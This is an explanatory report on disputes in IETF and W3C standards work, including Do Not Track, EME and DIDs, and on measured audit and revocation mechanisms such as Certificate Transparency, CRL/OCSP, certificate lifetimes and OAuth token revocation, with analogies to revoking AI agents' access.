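These disputes are well known partly because someone lost badly or resigned, and most IETF drafts cause much less trouble. The cases are also not independent tests of the IETF's rules, since TLS plays a part in nearly all of them and several people appear in more than one. Many of the accounts come from participants. No one can know whether a stricter chair would have made OAuth safer or merely less popular.

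Other examples are less favourable. In a critical talk about standards bodies, Gutmann described a TLS draft from 2008 and 2009 that helped enable an NSA backdoor in a random number generator. The draft never became an IETF standard, but RSA Security still implemented it in a software library.

IETF participants also still dispute how objections are handled. In April 2026 the cr.yp.to blog (2026) listed 22 participants who had opposed publishing another TLS draft and accused the chairs of taking almost a month to post a summary that misrepresented them. The blog is a party to the dispute, and by Resnick's principle the number of objectors matters less than whether the group answered them. Its complaint that the chairs had not reported what each person said is harder to dismiss, because without that record an outsider cannot check whether the group answered the objections.

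## Contested standards at W3C

Unlike the TLS chairs, W3C kept a full record of its dispute over Do Not Track. In July 2013 the chairs of that working group rejected a proposal from the advertising industry and explained why in about 40 single-spaced pages, with footnotes to the comments they had considered. Two months later the advertisers' main coalition left the group, and few websites ever honored the signal the group was designing.

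### Do Not Track

A news page usually contains adverts and invisible images that the browser fetches from other companies. Those companies can recognize the same browser on other sites and build a profile of the person using it. Do Not Track (DNT) let people ask them to stop. With the setting on, the browser added the line `DNT: 1` to each request. A value of 0 meant the person agreed to tracking, and no line meant the person had not chosen.

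In 2007, ten consumer groups called for a US Do Not Track list like the Do Not Call list for telemarketers. Browser makers began adding a Do Not Track signal in late 2010, partly in response to the Federal Trade Commission, and W3C's working group first met in September 2011. W3C's *Explanatory Memorandum for Working Group Decision* (2013), the chairs' account of the dispute, describes a plan for two documents, one defining the signal and the other defining what a website had to do on receiving it. The signal was easy to send, and Shane Wiley of Yahoo, citing Mozilla, said it took 13 lines of code.

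The other document was much harder, because the group could not agree on what "tracking" meant. The chairs' draft of June 2013 covered keeping or using any records that could be associated with a particular user, browser or device, and then listed permitted uses. The Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA), a coalition of advertising trade groups, wanted the term to cover only the addresses of the sites a person had visited. Under its version, an advertising company could work out a person's interests from those sites, delete the addresses, and keep interest scores attached to that person's cookie. Wiley gave the example of a cookie with a score of 4 for off-road vehicles and 14 for intending to buy flowers. The person would still see targeted adverts with DNT switched on. Apple's representative and a publishers' association objected, as did the consumer advocates.

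Advertisers also wanted to keep detailed browsing records for audits. One of their representatives said that US accounting law required some records to be kept for up to seven years, and that an industry body normally expected a year's worth as proof that adverts had appeared. Consumer advocates gave up on one compromise largely because advertisers would still have kept the records for purposes like these. A proposal for long-lived logs in an agent protocol is likely to lead to a similar argument.

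### The default setting

In February 2012, at a White House event, the Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA) said it would start work on honoring browser signals and expected to finish within nine months. On 31 May, Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send `DNT: 1` unless the user turned it off. In *Advancing Consumer Trust and Privacy* (2012), Microsoft argued that privacy should be the default and that people could choose to share more if they saw a benefit. It also acknowledged that there was no agreement on how websites should respond to the signal, and that its own advertising business did not yet respond to it. The same day, the Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade group, called the decision "a step backwards in consumer choice" in *“Do Not Track” Set to “On” By Default in Internet Explorer 10* (2012).

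The working group agreed in June that browsers should not send the signal by default. Fielding and Singer (2019) explain in *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)*, the final text on the signal, that websites will treat DNT as a person's preference only if they believe the person deliberately chose it. An auditor reviewing an agent's payment would similarly find it hard to treat the "consent" on record as the traveller's choice if it came from a setting the traveller never saw.

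Microsoft then moved the choice into the Windows 8 setup screens. Its chief privacy officer, Lynch (2012), explained that "Express Settings" would turn DNT on and "Customize" would let people turn it off. Roy Fielding, an editor of the DNT specification and a founder of the Apache web server project, responded by changing Apache to ignore the signal from Internet Explorer 10. Apache ran about 60% of websites at the time, according to The Register's *Apache man disables Internet Explorer 10 privacy setting* (2012).

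James Grimmelmann, a law professor, warned that some website operators might get into trouble with regulators because they did not know their software was discarding the signal. Fielding (2012) answered that only the change made it possible to deploy DNT for browsers that followed the rules. This argument has some merit, because a website that cannot tell a choice from a default has an excuse to ignore both. But the change also let one engineer affect millions of people's requests without their knowledge.

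The advertisers had a simpler reason to worry about defaults. If a website earned $3 per thousand targeted adverts and $1 per thousand untargeted ones, a 1% opt-out rate would cut its revenue by less than 1%, but a 50% rate would cut it by a third. In April 2013, fewer than 2 million of the more than 300 million Americans were using the DAA's own opt-out. By July, Mike Zaneis of the Interactive Advertising Bureau said that 20–25% of the users its members saw were sending DNT, and he expected the figure to approach 50%. He told the group that treating the signal as an industry opt-out was "no longer tenable".

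### The departures and the closure

The chairs chose the June draft over the DAA's text on 15 July 2013. W3C wrote in *Establishing the Meaning of Do Not Track*, "Consensus does not mean unanimity." Fielding complained that the chairs had weighed the objections to the DAA's text but not those to their own draft. His employer, Adobe, thought the June draft's definition of tracking was too broad.

Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford researcher who had helped write the original DNT proposal, resigned at the end of the month. In his letter, *Resignation from the Tracking Protection Working Group* (2013), he counted ten in-person meetings, 78 conference calls and 7,148 emails. He wrote that the group was 18 months behind schedule and had no clear rules for making decisions, calling this "the absence of process". A colleague who had supported the June draft replied that the chairs' decision was the most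 fundamental step in two years toward resolving the key issues.

The DAA left on 17 September. In its withdrawal letter, Mastria (2013) wrote that the group still had not defined tracking or the harm it was trying to prevent, and that W3C was built to settle technical questions, not public policy. Mastria also blamed Peter Swire, who had recently stepped down as co-chair, for abandoning W3C's procedure. Swire (2013) replied that the group had spent more time on the DAA's proposals than on anyone else's, and that the procedure came from W3C staff and predated Swire's appointment. Swire no longer saw any workable route to a standard that both sides would actively support. In *Digital Ad Lobby withdraws from Do-Not Track at WC3*, the Center for Digital Democracy, a consumer group, blamed the advertisers. Some of the DAA's member associations stayed in the group (NextTV, *DAA Exits W3C Do Not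 Track Working Group*). But by June 2014 the DAA was asking W3C to end the work (Associations Now, 2014).

W3C continued the work. The document on the signal became a candidate recommendation in August 2015, and the one on compliance followed in April 2016. The next step required evidence that people were using them, and there was too little. W3C closed the group on 17 January 2019 because "adoption has not proceeded" (Jia, 2019). Apple removed DNT from Safari the following month, according to the University of Oxford (2020). By then the setting could help trackers tell one browser from another.

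The finished text contained useful ideas about audit and revocation. A website could publish a status file at a fixed address, with a letter showing whether it tracked people (T), did not (N), or disregarded the signal (D), and with links to outside audits. A person who had allowed a site to track could delete that permission, and the site had to respect the deletion and ask again before restoring the permission. A permission could also expire after a set number of seconds.

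But the links to audits were optional, the status letter was the site's own claim, and a person who deleted a permission could not see whether the tracking had stopped. Fielding and Singer left limits on what a site could collect to separate compliance rules. *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (Doty, West and colleagues, 2019) set out one list of such rules, which applied only to sites that claimed to follow it. Fielding and Singer assumed that "the social and regulatory environment will be sufficient to punish" sites that abused the permission system. W3C's *Do Not Track and the GDPR* (2018) reported that all the major browsers sent the header, but that only Microsoft's browsers and some extensions handled permissions for individual sites.

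Much of the delay came from requiring consensus, because each side could block the other's definition. But the group finished both texts after the DAA left, and websites still did not adopt them, so the consensus requirement does not explain the outcome. A faster group might have held advertisers to their February 2012 promise. However, the advertisers made that promise when few people opted out, and Zaneis's statement suggests they would have dropped it once the signal became popular, whatever W3C had published.

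### Encrypted Media Extensions

Film studios license video to streaming companies on condition that viewers can't easily copy it. Browsers used to enforce this through plugins, which were separate programs that users had to install. Encrypted Media Extensions (EME) is an interface that lets a web page play protected video without one. It works in four steps:

1. The page loads an encrypted video, and the browser reports that it needs a key.
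2. The page asks a decryption module in the browser for a license request and sends this to the streaming company's server.
3. The server checks that the viewer has paid and returns a license, which the page passes to the module.
4. The module decrypts the video without revealing the key to the viewer.

EME standardizes how the page and the module communicate. ETCentric's *W3C Officially Recommends EME Spec for DRM Protection* explains that the module remains proprietary.

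Many people objected to any W3C involvement in digital rights management (DRM), technology that restricts copying. In early 2013 the chairs of W3C's HTML group asked W3C's management whether the work was in scope, and on its advice ruled that it was. Others had objected that the draft lacked enough detail for developers to build compatible software. Ruby, writing for the chairs, found much of this input too vague and asked for specific bug reports by 15 February. Bug reports are a sensible way to improve a specification, but they did not suit people who objected to DRM itself rather than to a flaw in the draft.

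The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group and W3C member, eventually offered a compromise. Laws in the US and elsewhere make it illegal to break the technical locks on copyrighted works, sometimes even for an otherwise lawful purpose, so a security researcher who takes a decryption module apart to look for flaws may risk a lawsuit. The EFF proposed a covenant under which W3C members would promise not to use these laws against such researchers or others doing otherwise lawful work, such as adapting video for disabled people. The covenant would have extended W3C's existing policy of requiring members to give up some of their patent rights over its standards. In return, the EFF would "stand down" over EME, in the words of the EFF's Cory Doctorow, quoted by InfoQ (2017).

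W3C announced on 6 July 2017 that its Director, Tim Berners-Lee, had decided to publish EME without a covenant. The EFF appealed, arguing that W3C had never put the covenant to its members. The appeal needed support from 5% of members and received it. Mercier (2017), for W3C, announced a four-week vote in which members could approve the decision, reject it or abstain. The vote did not resolve the EFF's complaint because the covenant itself was not on the ballot.

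It was the first such appeal, according to *EFF Resigns From Web Consortium In Wake of EME DRM Standardization*, a summary by the reader Frobnicator on the news site Slashdot. Patrick Durusau, a blogger who opposed EME, quoted W3C's count of 108 in favor, 57 against and 20 abstentions. That is 58.4% in favor, or about 65% excluding abstentions. W3C did not publish how each member had voted. It published the standard on 18 September, and the EFF resigned the same day.

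W3C argued that hundreds of millions of people wanted to watch video that its owners would release only with protection, and that they should be able to watch it safely and without plugins. Its announcement also pointed out that the main browsers had already adopted EME. Techdirt's *EFF Resigns From W3C After DRM In HTML Is Approved In Secret Vote* (2017) argued that W3C allowed no real debate once Netflix and the Hollywood studios' trade association had insisted on DRM.

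It is hard to blame or credit consensus for this outcome, because nearly a third of the voters were opposed and W3C settled the matter through a Director's ruling and then a majority vote, the kind of head count Resnick warned the IETF against. The commercial pressure was strong because browser makers wanted their users to have Netflix. If W3C had refused to endorse EME, they would almost certainly have kept it anyway. W3C might have obtained a covenant in exchange for its endorsement, but it is unclear how much the companies would have conceded for it, since EME already worked.

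The covenant matters for auditability because some checks are possible only from outside. Suppose a travel company's agent keeps using an access token after the customer has withdrawn it. The company's own log might not show this, and a researcher checking for it might have to probe the company's software against its wishes. The AAIF could ask its members, many of whom build the software a researcher would want to test, to promise not to sue over good-faith testing. This would help without changing the specification, but it would not bind companies outside the foundation or give anyone access to systems that run on a company's own servers.

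### Decentralized Identifiers

A decentralized identifier (DID) is a name for a person, organization or thing that does not depend on a central registry. It has three parts, as in `did:example:1234`. The second part, `example`, names a "method", a set of rules for finding a short document about the identifier. The document usually lists public keys. If an agent signs a booking request, an airline can look up the agent's document and check the signature against the keys listed there. Some proposals for identifying AI agents build on DIDs.

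W3C's specification, DID Core, defines the format of the identifier and the document but does not define any methods. One method may keep its documents on a blockchain and another on an ordinary website. The specification requires the designers of a method to explain how an owner can deactivate an identifier or state that this is impossible. Two agents could therefore both have valid DIDs, only one of which can be deactivated.

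The working group finished DID Core in 2021. Sporny, one of its editors, counted 40 member companies in favor of publication, but Google, Apple and Mozilla each made a formal objection. PortSwigger's *DID promises to give web users more control over their digital identities* reports Google's argument that DID Core is useless by itself because every method must be specified separately. An airline that supports three methods cannot check a signature from an agent that uses a fourth, even if both follow DID Core. Steele (2022) listed the other remaining concerns as centralization and sustainability. Some methods use blockchains that consume a lot of electricity.

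The group's supporters replied that its charter excluded work on particular methods and that it had met the requirement for two independent implementations of each feature, according to notes from a workshop on the dispute (IIW's *14C/ Formal Objections on the DID Spec*). Sporny referred the objectors to the charter's success criteria. Reed, whose company Evernym had brought its work to W3C, thought the objections rested on misunderstandings and said they had shaken Evernym's confidence in W3C.

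Supporters also complained that the objectors had rarely taken part and had waited until the end. Biometric Update reported that supporters saw this as an abuse of process. The complaint is fair to Google and Apple but less fair to Mozilla. When W3C asked its members about the charter in 2019, Google did not respond, Apple abstained, and Mozilla objected but did not file a formal objection, according to a correction that one participant sent to W3C about its *Report for the DiD Formal Objections*. Mozilla had evidently objected early, but in a form that did not require an answer.

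W3C was then experimenting with the council that has since replaced the Director. Sporny pointed out that the three companies could end up helping to judge their own objections. Steele noted that only members could read W3C's summary of the objections, so outsiders had to rely on participants' accounts. On 30 June 2022, W3C's *Disposition of comments and Director's decision on DiD 1.0* (2022) announced that the Director, Berners-Lee, had overruled all three objections after hearing from the objectors, the working group and W3C's Technical Architecture Group. DID Core became a standard on 19 July, and the decision left standard DID methods for the working group's next charter.

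The objections delayed publication by about nine months but did not change what an implementer had to build. The gap the objectors identified already existed, and it probably suited both the consensus process and the companies involved. Companies that had already built products on different methods could agree on a common format much more easily than on whose method to keep. The OAuth group had made a similar choice when it left disputed matters optional. The objectors had interests too, since Google and Apple run sign-in services that DIDs could compete with. Those interests may explain their motives, but they don't invalidate the argument about methods.

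### Objections and power over deployment

Losing an argument at W3C hurt some of these participants much more than others. The DAA lost the DNT group's July 2013 decision on which draft to use, but its members ran the advertising servers and could ignore whatever the group published. The consumer advocates who won that decision got almost nothing, because the companies that had to carry it out opposed it. Google, Apple and Mozilla lost their objections to DIDs, but nobody could make them support DIDs in their browsers. When the EFF lost over EME, it had no product from which it could leave EME out.

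This problem remains when a council replaces the Director. In June 2026 the W3C Council ruled on an objection to a specification for presenting digital credentials, such as a driving license, to a website (W3C, 2026). The specification relies on an ISO standard that is not freely available. The Council agreed that this raised "serious concerns", but it overruled the objection, partly because of the "deployment reality" that the specification was meant to address. An outsider may therefore have to buy the ISO standard before checking software against the specification.

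Global Privacy Control (GPC), DNT's successor, has been more successful. It is also a single line that a browser adds to its requests, but several US states require companies to obey it. *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on web tracking, credits California's 2022 settlement with the cosmetics retailer Sephora with establishing that ignoring GPC breaks the state's privacy law. According to *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026), Colorado and Connecticut have also brought enforcement actions, California will require every browser to offer the signal from 2027, and compliance is improving steadily but slowly. GPC is mainly a request not to sell or share data, so it requires less of companies than DNT did, but the two signals differ much more in their legal force than in their technology.

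*Exercising the CCPA Opt-out Right on Android* (2024) describes a Berlin court ruling that required LinkedIn to respect the DNT signal, though it may turn out to be an isolated case. W3C's group had worked on DNT for more than seven years without being able to require anyone to respect the signal. For an agent protocol, a regulator or a card company could similarly make prompt revocation a condition of taking payments from agents. They would still need a specification clear enough to enforce, and an objector inside the standards body could be useful in producing one.

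## Measurements of audit and revocation on the web

On the web, a few browser makers already act like that card company. Before a browser opens an encrypted connection, the website must present a certificate, which is a statement, signed by a certificate authority (CA), that a particular public key belongs to a particular domain. The browser accepts certificates from any CA on a list that its maker controls. Whoever holds the matching private key can pass as the website, so a certificate is a grant of authority, much like an agent's access token. If a CA issues one to the wrong person, someone needs to be able to discover the mistake and revoke the certificate. Engineers have specified mechanisms for both, and researchers have measured some of the results.

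### A public log of certificates

In the summer of 2011 an attacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch CA, and issued certificates for many well-known websites. On 28 August someone used one of them to intercept the traffic of people in Iran. Laurie writes in *Certificate Transparency* that DigiNotar had known of the break-in for more than a month and had no complete record of the false certificates. Later analysis found at least 531. The company went bankrupt in September. The Dutch government also used DigiNotar certificates, so when browsers stopped trusting them, people in the Netherlands could not buy and sell cars or clear customs electronically.

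Browsers trusted several hundred CAs, and any of them could vouch for any domain. Laurie and other engineers at Google wanted a remedy that would not slow down web pages, force everyone to switch on the same day, or ask users to make decisions they didn't understand. They settled on Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that works in five steps:

1. Before issuing a certificate, the CA sends a copy to a log, a server that publishes every certificate it accepts.
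2. The log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate within a fixed time, typically 24 hours.
3. The CA puts timestamps from at least two logs inside the certificate. A browser that enforces the system rejects a certificate without them.
4. The log adds the certificate to its records and signs a short summary of everything it holds.
5. Monitors, which anyone can run, download the new entries and alert domain owners to certificates they did not request.

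The summary in step 4 comes from a Merkle tree, which uses a hash function to turn any data into a short fingerprint. Changing the data changes the fingerprint. Suppose a log holds eight certificates. It computes a fingerprint for each, then hashes them in pairs to get four new fingerprints, then two, and finally one, called the root. To prove that the third certificate is in the log, the operator supplies three fingerprints: those of the fourth certificate, the first pair, and the last four together. Anyone can combine these with the third certificate's fingerprint and check whether the result matches the root.

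This proof, called an inclusion proof, grows by only one fingerprint each time the log doubles in size. For a log with a billion certificates, it contains 30 fingerprints, which take up less than a kilobyte. A similar proof shows that today's log contains everything in yesterday's, so a monitor can tell if the operator has removed or altered an entry.

Google first planned to put the inclusion proof in the certificate. But a log keeps copies in several places, and these would have to agree before it could produce a proof, which might take hours or days during an outage. CAs would not accept the delay. The compromise was a signed timestamp, which is fast to issue but only shows that the log's operator has promised to publish the certificate.

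An airline could use the same structure to record what agents were authorized to do. Because bookings, unlike certificates, are private, the airline would publish only a fingerprint of each record, with a random number mixed in to stop anyone from guessing the contents. If the airline later showed an auditor an altered record, it would not match the published fingerprint.

### From an experiment to a requirement

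Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013), all Google employees, wrote the specification, RFC 6962, *Certificate Transparency*, as an individual draft without a working group, and the IETF published it as experimental. It required browsers to reject certificates that had no valid timestamp, but browsers did not do so at first. According to Certificate Transparency's *Our Story*, enforcing the rule for every website at once would have risked breaking many of them.

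Google's *Certificate Transparency* describes how Chrome introduced the requirement in three stages. From January 2015 it applied to extended validation (EV) certificates, for which the CA checks the owner's identity more thoroughly. Chrome extended it to new certificates from Symantec in June 2016, and then to all certificates issued after 30 April 2018. Apple introduced its own requirement in October 2018. Firefox did not follow on desktop computers until 2025, 12 years after the RFC.

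An IETF working group spent about seven years revising Certificate Transparency and published the new version as RFC 9162 in 2021. Treitz and Künnemann (2026), in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, know of no implementation that has adopted it. They found that the browsers all build on the first version and add their own policies, such as which logs to trust and how many timestamps to require.

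The logs are now moving to a design that is cheaper to run and did not come from the IETF. Let's Encrypt's *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight* (2025) reports that browsers had begun accepting the new logs but still required each certificate to use an old one as well. In August, *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) announced that Let's Encrypt would shut down its old logs in February 2026. In November, the Chrome team proposed dropping the requirement for an old log and asked for objections on a public mailing list, where anyone could comment but the browser makers would make the decision (DeBlasio, 2025, *Discussion*).

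### What the logs exposed

In September 2015 Google discovered that Symantec, one of the largest certificate authorities, had issued a certificate for google.com without permission. Symantec investigated and admitted to 23 such test certificates, affecting five organizations. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) reports that Google then found several more after searching the public logs for a few minutes. Another audit by Symantec found 164 more certificates for 76 domains and 2,458 for domains that had never been registered, so its first investigation had found less than 1% of the total.

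Google responded by requiring Symantec to log every certificate it issued. It also asked for an outside audit, partly to check whether Symantec's internal audit log was safe from tampering.

In January 2017 a post on a public Mozilla mailing list pointed out more questionable certificates. The investigation found that Symantec had let several other organizations issue certificates without proper oversight. Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) set out a schedule for withdrawing trust, starting with older certificates in April 2018 and finishing that October. Symantec agreed to sell its certificate business to DigiCert, a competitor.

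This is good evidence for auditability, because outsiders could check Symantec's account against records that Symantec did not control. Acting on the evidence was much slower, and Chrome took 21 months from the January post to stop trusting Symantec completely, because thousands of innocent websites needed time to replace their certificates. An agent platform with many customers might be equally hard to cut off.

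Besides exposing problems at Symantec, the logs helped Facebook discover in 2016 that someone inside the company had broken its certificate policy. They also showed that WoSign, a Chinese CA, had backdated certificates, and browsers later stopped trusting it.

A more recent case shows how a public record can fail. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian CA called Fina issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of Cloudflare's domain name lookup service. Fina called them internal tests. The certificates were in the public logs, and Cloudflare runs both a log and a monitor that alerts other companies to such certificates. But Cloudflare learned of them only in September 2025, from outsiders, after its staff had mishandled two reports.

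Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports three failures in the company's monitoring. Its monitor did not send alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses. Its filtering was too poor for staff to keep up with the volume of alerts, so it had left alerts off for some of its domains. Cloudflare also called its discovery of the certificates lucky, because most software that looks up domain names does not require certificates to be logged. Fina, the issuer, could have kept these certificates out of the logs, and any such software that trusted Fina would still have accepted them.

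If a company with specialist staff can miss 12 certificates over 18 months, a traveller is unlikely to read a log of an agent's every action. An audit record for agents probably needs software that compares each action with the original instruction and raises an alarm only when they differ.

### Whether the logs need trust

Laurie argued that Certificate Transparency introduces no new trusted party because anyone can check a log and prove that it misbehaved. Treitz and Künnemann tested this with Tamarin, a program other researchers had used to analyze TLS 1.3. They found that the system always identifies everyone responsible for a false certificate and never blames anyone innocent, but only if the log is honest.

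A dishonest log can sign a timestamp for a false certificate and then never publish the certificate. The victim's browser receives a valid timestamp, while monitors find nothing wrong. The browser could catch this by asking the log for an inclusion proof, but the request would tell the log's operator which website the person was visiting. No major browser requests these proofs, for reasons of privacy and speed.

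As a partial remedy, Chrome sends Google a random selection of timestamps from users who have opted in, and Google checks that the certificates are in the logs. Treitz and Künnemann show that this kind of auditing can remove the need to trust the log, whereas a rival proposal, in which browsers and websites exchange what they have seen of each log, does not. In practice the risk is smaller than the formal result might suggest, because an attacker would need control of a CA and at least two logs.

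### Revocation lists and OCSP

A certificate's owner who loses the private key asks the certificate authority (CA) to revoke the certificate. The CA then has to inform every browser that might encounter it, and there are two traditional ways to do this. With a certificate revocation list (CRL), the browser downloads and searches a signed file of the serial numbers of all the certificates the CA has revoked. With the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), the browser asks the CA about one certificate and gets a signed answer of good, revoked or unknown.

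OCSP uses less data, but each query reveals to the CA which website someone is visiting. A variant called stapling avoids this by having the website fetch a recent OCSP answer and send it to the browser with the certificate.

In *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI*, Liu, Tome and colleagues (2015) checked whether website owners, certificate authorities and browsers each did their part in certificate revocation. They extracted about 5 million valid website certificates from 74 scans of the IPv4 address space, made between October 2013 and March 2015. They also downloaded 2,800 revocation lists every day for six months.

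More than 8% of the unexpired certificates were revoked. Most of these revocations followed Heartbleed, a 2014 bug that could leak a server's private key. Before Heartbleed, the share was just over 1%, and *Revocation Statuses on the Internet* (2021) cites a similar figure, 1.29%, for periods without a mass revocation. So website owners did use the revocation system, but some left a revoked certificate in use on one of their servers.

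Checking whether a certificate had been revoked could require a browser to download a large file. The typical certificate's revocation list was 51 KB, and the largest list, one of Apple's, was 76 MB. OCSP stapling would have avoided much of this downloading, but only about 3% of certificates were served only by servers that supported it.

To test the browsers, Liu and colleagues created their own CA and set 30 combinations of browser and operating system to trust it. They built 244 test configurations, which included cases where the website's certificate was revoked, where an intermediate CA's certificate was revoked, and where the server with the revocation information was unreachable. A browser passed if it refused to load the page.

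No browser passed every test with its default settings, though Internet Explorer came closest. Firefox ignored revocation lists, and Chrome on a Mac did not check whether ordinary certificates had been revoked. None of the mobile browsers checked any certificate for revocation. The Android browsers requested a stapled revocation status from websites but ignored it, even when the status was "revoked".

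Chrome treated EV certificates differently from other certificates by checking every certificate in the chain. The protocol and software were the same for both, so the difference came from Google's policy.

Most browsers also accepted a website's certificate when they couldn't find out whether it had been revoked, a practice called soft-fail. An attacker who has stolen a website's key can then impersonate the site to someone on the same wireless network by blocking the browser's query to the CA. The certificate standard contributed to this because it classified the status as "undetermined" in such cases but did not specify what software should do next. A reviewer who had asked about the next step might have improved the text, although browser makers had a strong reason to choose soft-fail anyway, since users blame the browser if it refuses to load a page when a CA's server is down.

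Liu and colleagues describe website owners who said they had little reason to revoke certificates because browsers rarely checked for revocation, and browser makers who said they rarely checked because owners rarely revoked. This made the situation hard for any one party to change.

### Lists that browsers receive in advance

Google had a partial alternative, the CRLSet, which it compiled and sent to every copy of Chrome so that the browser could check for revocations without an online query. To keep the file under 250 KB, Google left out long lists and revocations made for less serious reasons. Liu and colleagues found only 41,105 of some 11.5 million revocations in it, or about 0.35%. Even for the 1,000 most popular domains, it contained 41 of 392 revocations. The revocations it included usually appeared within a day or two.

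Liu and colleagues suggested using a compressed filter to fit more revocations into the same space. The filter never misses a revoked certificate but sometimes flags a good one by mistake, so the browser has to check again. A complete list of certificates would have let the filter's designers correct those mistakes in advance, but nobody had one in 2015.

In 2017 James Larisch and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the 2015 study, used the public certificate logs to design CRLite, which compresses the revocations for every known certificate into a file small enough to send to browsers. Mozilla switched it on for desktop Firefox in 2025 and said it needed about 300 KB of downloads a day. The logs were an audit mechanism, but they also made revocation practical, because a browser maker can hardly distribute a complete list of revoked certificates without knowing which certificates exist.

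OCSP was declining at the same time. It was the only kind of revocation check offered by Let's Encrypt, a non-profit CA that issues free certificates, according to *How to Measure TLS, X.509 Certificates, and Web PKI* (2024). On 6 August 2025 Let's Encrypt turned off its OCSP service and moved to revocation lists. It gave privacy as the main reason, because a CA running OCSP could record which websites people visited and a government might demand the records. The service was also handling about 340 billion requests a month.

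### Shorter lives instead of revocation

The other response was to let certificates expire sooner. *Security of Alerting Authorities in the WWW* (2020) explains that browsers checked revocation poorly or not at all, partly because checks require network traffic, and that CAs and browser makers therefore negotiated shorter lifetimes.

A browser checks expiry by comparing the date in the certificate with its own clock. The check needs no network message, so an attacker gains nothing by blocking the network, and the check doesn't reveal to outsiders which page the person is visiting. The CA can end a website's authority by declining to renew its certificate. However, a stolen key remains useful until the certificate expires, unless the browser also has a good revocation list.

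The limits come from the CA/Browser Forum, a body in which CAs and browser makers vote separately, and from the browser makers' own rules:

| Certificates issued from | Maximum lifetime | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| April 2015 | 39 months | CA/Browser Forum |
| March 2018 | 825 days | CA/Browser Forum |
| September 2020 | 398 days | Apple, followed by other browser makers |
| March 2026 | 200 days | CA/Browser Forum |
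| March 2027 | 100 days | CA/Browser Forum |
| March 2029 | 47 days | CA/Browser Forum |

The 2020 limit began as a proposal that the forum rejected in 2019. It would have cut certificate lifetimes to about a year, and the browser makers supported it, but most CAs voted against it. A few months later Apple announced that its products would reject new certificates that lasted longer than 398 days. CAs had little choice but to comply, since few websites would buy a certificate that didn't work on an iPhone. When Apple proposed the 47-day schedule in 2025, no CA voted against it.

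Shorter lifetimes became practical because software can now renew certificates automatically. With a 47-day limit, a website will need at least eight certificates a year. Let's Encrypt had used 90-day certificates from the start, partly to encourage automation. The short lifetime helped in 2020, when Let's Encrypt found that a bug had let it issue about 3 million certificates without a required check. It revoked 1.7 million of them but left many of the others in place to avoid breaking the websites that used them. This was easier to justify because they would all expire within three months.

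For an agent, the equivalent is a token that lasts minutes. If the travel agent's token lasts five minutes and the traveller withdraws permission, the issuer refuses to renew it, and the agent loses access within five minutes even if the airline never checks for revocation. But the agent has to renew the token 288 times a day, and it stops working if the issuer has an outage.

### Revoking OAuth tokens

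OAuth has its own versions of these mechanisms, and how well they work depends on the type of access token. An opaque token is a random string that means nothing to the airline, so the airline has to look it up with the issuer. A self-contained token, usually a JSON Web Token (JWT), lists who issued it, what it permits and when it expires, and the issuer digitally signs all of this. The airline can verify the signature itself, which is fast and works even if the issuer is offline.

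But the signature stays valid after the traveller withdraws permission, so the airline keeps accepting the token until it expires. The issuer could replace its signing key, but that would cancel everyone else's tokens as well.

RFC 7009, from 2013, standardizes how an application asks the issuer of a token to revoke it, which it does by sending the token to a particular web address. The RFC requires issuers to support this for refresh tokens and recommends it for access tokens. The request must come from the application that holds the token. A travel-booking agent can use it to give up its access when a customer closes an account. A misbehaving agent may not send the request, and the customer would then have to find the right settings page on the issuer's website, which the RFC does not standardize.

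RFC 7662 (Justin Richer, 2015) covers the airline's side. In a process called introspection, the airline sends the token to the issuer, which replies whether the token is still active and may also say whom it belongs to and what it allows. Introspection is similar to OCSP and, like it, adds delay and reduces privacy. The airline can cache the answer to make fewer checks, but if it does so for ten minutes, a revoked token can keep working for that long. The airline must also decide what to do when the issuer doesn't answer. Because it loses a sale whenever it refuses a token, it has much the same incentive to soft-fail as a browser maker.

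Newer standards have the issuer send notifications instead. RFC 8417 (2018) defines a signed message for reporting security events. The OpenID Foundation, an industry body for login standards, built its Shared Signals Framework and a companion profile of specific events on that RFC. It approved final versions of both in September 2025. If the airline has subscribed, the issuer can notify it that a session has ended or that an account may be compromised.

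Microsoft uses a system of this kind for its business customers. Its services receive warnings about events such as a disabled account, so it lets tokens last up to 28 hours instead of about one. It says a warning may take up to 15 minutes to arrive. Microsoft runs both the issuer and the main services, which makes this much easier than it would be for an airline, a hotel and a bank with no common owner. The longer lifetime also adds a risk, because a service that misses the warning could keep accepting the token for the rest of the 28 hours.

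Liu and colleagues' study would be hard to repeat for OAuth because anyone who scans the internet can see certificates, whereas access tokens pass privately between companies. A researcher can test individual services by revoking a token and trying to use it again, but cannot count how many revoked tokens companies accept every day.

### Adding security to protocols already in use

Certificates at least had a field for revocation information early on. Bucknall and colleagues argue that security that engineers have to add to working protocols tends to spread slowly, even when the technology is ready. Their main example is HTTPS, the encrypted form of the web's protocol, whose specification the IETF published in 2000. In 2017, half of the most popular websites still used unencrypted connections by default, and most smaller ones did not support encryption at all. Certificates cost money and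 were notoriously difficult to install, and websites suffered little direct harm from going without them.

The growth of HTTPS has been attributed to three changes: Let's Encrypt made certificates free and easier to get, browsers began warning people about unencrypted websites, and the US government required all federal websites to support HTTPS by the end of 2016. Google reported in 2025 that 95–99% of page loads in Chrome used HTTPS, compared with 30–45% a decade earlier.

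The other three cases, IPv6, DNSSEC and RPKI, have moved more slowly. IPv6 provides far more internet addresses than the older IPv4. DNSSEC adds signatures to the system that turns domain names into addresses, and RPKI helps networks reject false claims about who controls a block of addresses.

| Addition | Specified | Current use | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS | 2000 | 95–99% of page loads in Chrome | Cost and difficulty of certificates |
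| IPv6 | 1998 | About 50% of users | Incompatible with IPv4, so early adopters paid to run both |
| DNSSEC | 2005 | Below 10% | Little benefit until others adopt it |
| RPKI | 2012 | About 50% | Coordination between organizations |

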